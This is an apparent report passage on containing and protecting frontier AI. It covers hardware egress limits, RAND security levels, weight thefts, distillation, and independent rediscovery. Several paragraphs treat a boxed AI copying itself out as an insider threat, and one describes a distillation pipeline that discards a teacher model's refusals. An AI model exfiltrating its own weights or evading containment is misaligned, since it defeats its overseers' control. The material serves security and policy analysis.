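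Compression may ease this conflict. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that ordinary language compresses extremely well, but weights are generally harder to compress. A developer that could compress its text to a tenth of the size could serve the same customers under a limit ten times as strict. At 100 kilobytes a second, the terabyte would take about 116 days to transfer.

The paper also suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would answer questions in only a few bits, and a weaker model would use those answers to write the full text that people read. This revives the yes-or-no oracle from the boxing literature, but now to make the weights harder to steal.

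In their preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made limits on outgoing data central to their design. They would put the most sensitive weights in isolated sections of a network, called weight enclaves, and enforce the limits in hardware, so that they would hold even if an attacker evaded every other defence. To save bandwidth, a developer could keep a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only the finished answer.

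Like other forms of isolation, this design can make a system less useful. Any data above the limit would have to be moved on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. The limit also works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. A dangerous model with 10 billion one-byte parameters would fill only 10 GB, and could be copied out in 2.8 hours at 1 MB a second. If developers learn to put the same abilities into smaller models, egress limits will protect those abilities less well.

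Limits on upload speed are almost useless for protecting code. Slowing the theft of 50 MB to 11.6 days would require a cap of 50 bytes a second, about as much as one fast reader needs, and a thief seldom needs the entire code base. Thiergart warned that valuable secrets can be just a couple of lines of code, and RAND noted that a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, is small enough for an engineer to leave with it in memory. More people also need to know the architecture, because researchers have to study it to improve it, while most of them can work with a model through software that never lets them copy its weights. A developer therefore can't restrict its code as tightly as its weights and keep its staff working.

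### How well laboratories guard their weights

Network speed is only one obstacle to theft, and attackers may not use the network at all. In a 2024 report, RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories that range from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Strong protection against one category does not protect against another. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which attackers a system could probably stop.

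| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storing weights only on servers, and security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that restricts how staff use the weights, and two independent layers of security |
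| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for storing weights, and eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters especially for a boxed AI because SL2 does not cover insiders. The people who built the box and guard it are insiders, and some of them may have a reason to take a copy.

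The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Laboratories do not publish their security levels, so outsiders cannot check estimates of them. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group that includes security staff from AI companies, gave her own estimate that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She said a few might have begun on SL4, and some still seemed to be much further behind. If she was right, most leading laboratories could not count on stopping even the standard operations of a capable state, though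 they may have improved since.

The draft standard of March 2026 treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues planned for attackers with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years to work and budgets of up to $1 billion. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist. They wanted accelerators that would decrypt weights only inside the chip, so that a thief who copied the encrypted file without the keys could not run the model. Commercial chips did not yet meet these requirements, and the manufacturers did not claim to protect them against physical attack. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national sprint to SL5.

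Thiergart and colleagues wrote that a main reason to build SL5 is a laboratory coming close to fully automating AI research, and noted that OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. On those dates, the weights most worth stealing could exist before the security meant to protect them. The task force wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, but they would have to order hardware and construct buildings years in advance.

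Protection against thieves also helps to box an AI. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows an AI trying to copy itself out as much as it slows a spy. Thiergart and colleagues classed such an AI as a distinct form of insider threat, but their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at it. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that nothing could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and that strong containment could only give people time to find better solutions. Her reason for wanting SL5 is therefore close to Yampolskiy's for wanting a box.

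Few thefts of weights were publicly known, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters report on letters from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman. At the end of September 2026, Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for records of every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic had more often complained that Chinese firms trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, which requires no theft of files.

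The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that weights are safe. RAND reported that most intrusions by highly capable attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about had never become public. A spy service that stole a model would have every reason to use it quietly, whereas the LLaMA leak became public because people posted the model online.

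The most recent reported theft was at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for developers and has more than 10,000 customers. On 24 October 2026, attackers entered its development systems through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reported that the company said the compromised data included model weights and datasets. In a first breach weeks earlier, intruders had used the company's internal credentials to reach some customers' datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

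Fireworks AI is not a frontier laboratory, and anyone can already download the open models it hosts. The private weights in its systems would mostly have been versions that customers had adapted, so the theft probably released no new dangerous capabilities. But the attackers got in through a supplier's supplier, which the customers had not chosen and could not inspect. A frontier developer that rents computers or lets another company run its model takes the same kind of risk.

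## How methods and abilities spread without the files being taken

A rival can build an equivalent system without copying any of the first developer's files. It might learn how the developer trained its model from papers, former employees, suppliers or spies, and then repeat the work. It might also ask the finished model many questions and train its own model on the answers. The original AI can stay in its box while this happens, and defences that keep the weights from leaving do little to prevent either method.

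### Methods that fit in a sentence

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. For a fixed amount of computation, they recommended training a smaller model on more text, about twenty tokens for every weight. DeepMind's demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed a model four times its size that had taken about as much computation to train. That recommendation fits in fewer than 100 bytes. Under an egress limit of 50 bytes a second, it would get out in two seconds, while a terabyte of weights would take some 630 years.

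Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, call such techniques and design know-how algorithmic insights. They saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. (Google published it in 2017, so nobody had to eavesdrop.)

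How hard an insight is to guard depends on its size, how many employees need it, where they record it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but traces of a training method remain in the code, documents, chat messages and memories of the people who apply it. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors know that such a model is possible and worth building.

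A thief can apply a stolen method to every model they train afterwards, though they can't run it as they could run stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Anyone who had obtained it before it was published could have improved every language model they later built.

A group that learns how a system was built still needs chips, data and engineers to rebuild it, which is why governments try to control the chips. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Methods that improve a model after its main training run need less hardware and are often cheap, so a small group could apply them to an open-weight model. A group that could not use a stolen method itself might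 sell it to one that could.

### Staff, suppliers and spies

Employees who change jobs can often legally take their know-how with them. In California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Departing engineers are still not allowed to take documents or disclose trade secrets. Laboratories compete hard to hire them. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

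It is difficult to prove in court that a secret moved with an employee. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain trade secrets, including source code. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not alleged facts that showed misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new complaint. The judge did not decide whether any secrets had passed to OpenAI.

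A supplier that writes training examples for a laboratory can see which abilities the laboratory is trying to improve, and it may work for several competitors at once. When Meta bought 49% of one such supplier, Scale AI, in June 2025, Google reportedly planned to take its business elsewhere.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 ways for an insight to leak and asked 20 experts about the attackers and defences. The experts were most worried about people, including employees who give away too much at conferences or in casual conversation. They thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or a careless former employee. The developer's own AI coding assistant, if it has access to the whole code base, might also show an engineer a method that the engineer has no permission to see.

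The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The RAND researchers give the example of an invented laboratory where the training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under stricter rules, someone with access writes a summary that answers her question but leaves out the techniques. At the strictest level, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, Dr Chen does not know who is on the other team, and staff carry the summary across on removable media.

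Such a laboratory might also need on-site living quarters and limits on travel. The experts mostly agreed that these measures would greatly reduce productivity but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it. Research suffers in particular, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* (chapter *Lock Down the Labs*) that laboratories needed to protect their methods several years before they needed equally strong protection for their weights. He expected the weights of 2024 to be obsolete soon, so stealing them would do limited damage. But researchers were already developing the methods he expected to produce AGI, and a spy who stole those would not have to wait for the finished model.

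He estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. Two years of unshared progress would be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten times larger, and four years to having one a hundred times larger. He thought American export controls on chips might triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories. On those figures, a leak of one year's methods would cancel out the controls. His larger numbers depend on American laboratories being years ahead in their methods, which outsiders cannot easily check.

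Until a couple of years before he wrote, laboratories published most of the important ideas, so there was less to steal. Now that the leaders had stopped publishing, he expected them to pull away from everyone else unless their secrets leaked. He thought leaks were likely because thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and a spy could learn a lot by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese state, and that nobody would be able to undo it.

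Aschenbrenner still believed the secrets were defensible, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough, and an employer could vet and monitor that many. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that many AI techniques have to be shared widely among engineers before anyone can use them. He also recognized that laboratories might not act by themselves, because security that slowed research by 10% could hurt one company against its American rivals, even if the country would be better off if all of them accepted it.

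The period covered by Aschenbrenner's prediction ended in June 2026, but it is still hard to tell whether he was right. A successful spy would keep quiet, and a Chinese laboratory that used a similar method might have found it independently, as DeepSeek appears to have done with much of its reasoning model R1. The response he called for has been weaker than he hoped. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his essay's forecasts, Dubach judged that commercial deals and looser export controls had departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were still describing formal compartments and insider-threat programmes as steps developers could begin to take.

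### The OpenAI intrusion and the Ding case

A month after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the public learned of a 2023 breach at OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) relayed a New York Times account based on two people familiar with the matter. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

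*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI’s internal AI details in 2023* (2024). Nobody has shown that a competitor used the material, but the breach took well over a year to become public. The models were on better-protected systems, but engineers had written about them on the forum, where the hacker could read the details.

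The case of Linwei Ding is much better documented because it went to trial. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the computing systems that train its AI models. Prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the final indictment cited more than 1,000 files about Google's specialised AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

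During the same period, a start-up in China called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that described his experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while he was in China, an intern used his identification card to make it appear that he was at the office.

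In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported that he found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it.

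On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions are a government decision and do not restore the espionage convictions.

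The courts have found, subject to the appeal, that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that anyone built anything with them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that his lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The files might have saved a competent team some expensive mistakes in building a training cluster.

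### Training one model on another's answers

A rival who learns a developer's methods learns how to produce an ability. Through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model, a rival can acquire part of the ability without knowing how the original developer produced it.

Suppose a company wants its own model, the student, to be better at programming. It opens accounts with the teacher's developer and sends the teacher several hundred thousand programming problems, chosen to cover the skills it wants. It runs the programs it gets back and discards those that fail. It also discards any refusals, so the student need not learn to refuse as the teacher does. Then it trains the student on the remaining problems and answers, much as it would on any other text. It can then test the student and send the teacher more problems of the kinds the student still gets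 wrong.

The training step adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. For a problem x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it reduces the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all n tokens, where p is the probability the student gives each token after seeing the problem and the earlier tokens. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the sum, and raising the probability to 50% reduces this to 0.7.

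In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a form of distillation in which the student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for all the possible answers. These carry more information than the answer alone, because they show which alternatives were nearly as likely. A developer that distils its own model has access to all these probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the text, so its student model needs more examples to learn the same thing.

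Early results suggested that outsiders gained little from training on a model's answers. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but more careful tests showed that the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's confident style. On tasks that the collected answers did not cover well, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. A model can learn a writing style from a modest number of examples, but it can learn new facts only if the examples contain them and it has enough weights to store them.

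Reasoning transferred much better. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning from its R1 model, to train several smaller open models made by other companies. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, it solved 47%. The model had already learned the mathematics in its original training, and the examples trained it to use that knowledge in long, self-correcting chains of steps.

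DeepSeek owned the teacher model in this experiment, so it had the complete reasoning. Some American companies show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning, or just the answer, partly to make copying harder. DeepSeek's researchers thought that going beyond the current limits of intelligence might still require stronger base models and more large-scale trial-and-error training. A rival that relies on distillation alone is likely to stay behind its teacher, because it learns from the teacher's answers, but it doesn't need to overtake the teacher to create a second dangerous system.

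Some traits pass to the student without appearing in the answers. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and found that a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect generally failed when teacher and student had different base models. A rival's model would therefore probably not inherit hidden traits this way, but a developer that distils its own boxed model into a product might pass them on.

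### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic bars the use of its services in China, citing legal, regulatory and security risks, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, thus accounted for less than 1% of the claimed traffic.

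OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Both companies' accusations rest largely on their own accounts and on records that outsiders cannot inspect, and both have a commercial interest in making their competitors' achievements look copied.

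DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of OpenAI's charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which could include text generated by other companies' AI. This reply was about R1 and does not address Anthropic's later figures.

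The parties also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and says frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to competitors distilling its models through false accounts and against its terms of service. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

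Even if the figures are accurate, they do not measure how much distillation improved the Chinese models. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion it reported using in the main training of its V3 model. So little text could not have given a model its general knowledge. It could have helped in later training, where DeepSeek's own experiment needed only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary models into good reasoners. At the same rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, a large amount for that stage.

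Just Security considers it clear that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. They also cite analysts who estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, which suggests that it was doing much more than copying. Measuring how much a rival's outputs contributed would require training the same model with and without them, and only the accused companies have what they need to do that.

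Distillation is cheap, however much it contributes. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model in 2025, the 32 billion tokens in this example would cost about $480,000, less than 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The $480,000 excludes the cost of the questions and of training the student.

### What isolation costs

Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so a strict box blocks this route completely, but its developer then earns nothing from outside users. Egress limits don't stop distillation, because they are meant to let the model's answers through, and a distiller needs only those answers.

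The next table shows what 16 million queries could yield under different kinds of access, again assuming 2,000 tokens per full answer and four bytes per token.

| Access | What outsiders could collect | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All income from outside users |
| Yes-or-no answers only | At most 2 megabytes | Nearly all of the model's usefulness |
| Full answers for a few vetted customers | Up to 128 gigabytes, if customers copy or pass on the answers | Most of the market |
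| Full answers for the public, reasoning hidden | 128 gigabytes, through false accounts if necessary | Customers cannot follow the model's reasoning |
| Full answers and reasoning for the public | More than 128 gigabytes, including the most useful training material | The strongest protection against copying |

A developer that gives customers limited access to a boxed model can cap the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns, but a cap low enough to stop distillation would also drive away legitimate customers. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic described average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work.

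The developer might instead keep its strongest model boxed and sell a weaker student model trained on its outputs. That would bring in money, and competitors could query only the student. They could still copy whatever the student had learned from the boxed model, so the developer would have to leave dangerous subjects out of the student's training and test whether it had picked them up anyway. If customers wanted a better product, the developer would have to put more of the boxed model's abilities into the next student, and competitors could copy those too.

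## Independent rediscovery

Even if a developer locks up its weights, vets its staff and turns away every outside customer, a rival might still build an equivalent system through its own research. The developer's lead lasts only until someone else makes the same discoveries. Egress limits and background checks don't extend that lead, because the rival needs nothing from inside the first project.

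### Why separate groups find the same thing

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. They thought this happened because an invention combines things that already exist. Once the parts are common knowledge and people want the result, several people are likely to put the parts together.

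The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that repeated discovery is the normal case, and that many discoveries seem to have a single discoverer only because other people dropped the problem when they read the answer. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 repeated discoveries, 179 of which had exactly two discoverers. The discoverers were within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases but ten years or more apart in about a third, so even a discovery that somebody is bound to repeat may take a long time to be repeated.

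A well-known weakness of these lists is that nobody has a firm rule for what counts as the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn examined twelve scientists often credited with discovering the conservation of energy and found that no two had said the same thing. Historians had grouped them in hindsight. The lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they can't show how often discoveries are repeated.

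Dean Simonton (1979) tried to fill that gap with a chance model. If many people each have a small chance of making a given discovery, the number who succeed should follow a Poisson distribution, and he found that the published lists fit a distribution with a mean near 1. With a mean of exactly 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%. Rediscovery would then be far from inevitable, since only about four in ten of the discoveries that anyone makes would have more than one discoverer.

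AI developers have better odds than that because they all start from the same published design, the transformer, use the same free programming tools, and score their models on many of the same tests. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more weights, data and compute. Any laboratory that believed the formulas could see that a bigger model was worth building. Kuhn's objection also matters less here. Historians want to know whether two people had the same idea, but a second AI that can do the same harmful things is dangerous even if its developer used a different method.

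### Knowing that it can be done

A rival that learns a system exists gains useful information even if it learns nothing about how the system works. Suppose a laboratory can think of ten approaches to a problem, each costing $50 million to try, and believes there is only a 20% chance that any of them will work. If one works, the laboratory will find it after 5.5 attempts on average, for $275 million. If none does, it will spend the full $500 million. Averaged over both cases, it expects to spend about $2.3 billion per success, and it may sensibly decide not to start.

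Then a competitor announces that it has solved the problem, and its approach must be one of the ten. The announcement contains no technical details, but it reduces the expected cost to $275 million, an eighth of what it was. If the competitor also accidentally reveals something that rules out six of the approaches, the expected cost falls to $125 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why the announcement can be worth more than the technical hint.

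Secrecy is an incomplete defence against independent rediscovery. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 confirmed that a bomb was possible, and six days later the United States government released the Smyth Report, which described its methods for producing the nuclear material.

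A developer that discloses what its boxed AI can do lets governments and defenders prepare, but also shows every competitor that the capability is within reach. Staying silent keeps that information from rivals, but the developer then gives up outside scrutiny of its box.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how close a country could get to a nuclear weapon using open literature. The name referred to the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

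They considered a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and rejected it as too easy to show much skill. They chose the harder plutonium implosion design, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides until a chain reaction starts. When they needed an experiment, they described it in detail, and experienced Livermore staff worked out what would have happened and sent back the result.

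By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. Dobson and Selden later said they had been told it would have produced an explosion roughly as large as Hiroshima's. Large parts of the public version of the official report are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check the assessment.

The physicists never had to obtain plutonium, shape it, cast the explosives or make the parts fit together. Their tests took place on paper, so there were no accidents, and people who already knew how to build a bomb supplied the results. The physicists also knew from the start that plutonium bombs worked. The experiment therefore shows that a few competent newcomers could repeat the design work once others had shown it was possible, but not that they could have produced a weapon.

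In AI, the closest equivalent to plutonium is compute, which a newcomer also needs before a good design is useful. But a newcomer to AI can get reliable feedback much more easily. It can test an idea by training small models and scoring them on public benchmarks, whereas the Livermore physicists could learn how their design behaved only from the laboratory that employed them.

### Unwritten skill and "uninvention"

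The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew a different lesson from nuclear history in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. American weapons designers told them in interviews that computer programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, so a designer needed judgement to know when to trust the results. New designers took years to develop that judgement by working alongside experienced ones.

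MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that had plenty of written information. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test a copy until August 1949. British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain still took more than five years from deciding to build a bomb to first testing one in 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers everywhere stopped working and trained no successors, the skill would die with them and nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". A later generation could build them again, but it would have to reinvent much of what its predecessors knew.

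The argument is plausible, though lack of skill explains only part of those delays. Both countries also had to build reactors and factories to make plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. And a country starting again would still know that the bomb works, which the first designers didn't know.

Training a large AI model also takes unwritten skill. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3, its engineers kept a logbook that the company later published. Over about two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines, and the engineers repeatedly changed the settings when training became unstable. Readers of the logbook will recognise some of these problems sooner, but they will still have to decide how to handle the problems in their own training runs.

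Copying a finished model takes none of this skill. Each new nuclear bomb has to be manufactured, so a country that loses its skilled workers eventually loses the ability to make more. A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, and someone with no idea how to train the model can make a thousand more copies. AI could therefore be uninvented in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense only if its developers stopped training models and also deleted every copy of the dangerous ones. They could conceivably delete a model that has never left their servers, but they would have no realistic hope of deleting every copy of one that strangers have downloaded. Users could also learn from a capable model some of the skill needed to build the next one.

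### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

Rivals did not really have to rediscover GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI kept the weights to itself, but its May 2020 paper explained the design and much of the training. Ben Cottier examined what happened next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). DeepMind trained a larger model, Gopher, by about the end of 2020 but did not announce it until December 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3, in May 2022 and offered the weights to researchers who applied.

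The lag was therefore about seven months until a second organisation had such a model, and about two years until researchers elsewhere could get the weights of a replica. OpenAI had published the main ideas, so neither figure measures how long it would take to think of them. Cottier found that the main obstacles were the cost of compute and the shortage of people with the engineering experience to use it. Most of the followers he studied were extending published research in their own way rather than trying to reproduce GPT-3 exactly.

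OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its design. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4 on them.

The next case is closer to real rediscovery. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on graded attempts) and that the model did better with more time to think. It hid the model's reasoning and did not publish the full training method. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and made the weights public.

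Researchers outside OpenAI had guessed that o1 might depend on elaborate methods, such as searching a tree of possible solutions or training a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well enough. It had more success with a simpler method, which gave its existing V3 model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded correct answers. During this training, an experimental version improved from about 16% to more than 70% on a difficult mathematics competition. Moonshot used a similar approach for Kimi k1.5, published within days of DeepSeek's R1, and also did without tree search or a step-by-step grader.

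OpenAI and DeepSeek reached the same simple method at almost the same time. This looks like what Robert Merton called a multiple discovery, although o1-preview had already shown that a solution existed. OpenAI claims that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, which would make the rediscovery less independent. The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 also understate the gap, because OpenAI had succeeded some time before it announced the result. Press reports of an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* date from November 2023, fourteen months before R1.

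### How far behind the followers are now

The most regular measurements of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI published an estimate that open-weight models were four months behind. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

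The estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by an average of four months uses a lenient test for catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, they were recalculated many times from random samples of the test results, and an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher raised the average lag to six months.

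Even the stricter figure can understate an individual developer's lead. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. It seems to have been the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, more than eight months after GPT-5's release. But GPT-5 remained the best model on the index until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so counting back from Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5's last day in the lead gives a lag of only five months. A developer estimating how long its boxed system will be unique needs the eight-month figure.

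A general score can also hide the abilities that matter most for safety. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of the lag in hacking ability. The analysis found that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

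AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, which ranged from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second kind was a simulated attack on a company's network. One such attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

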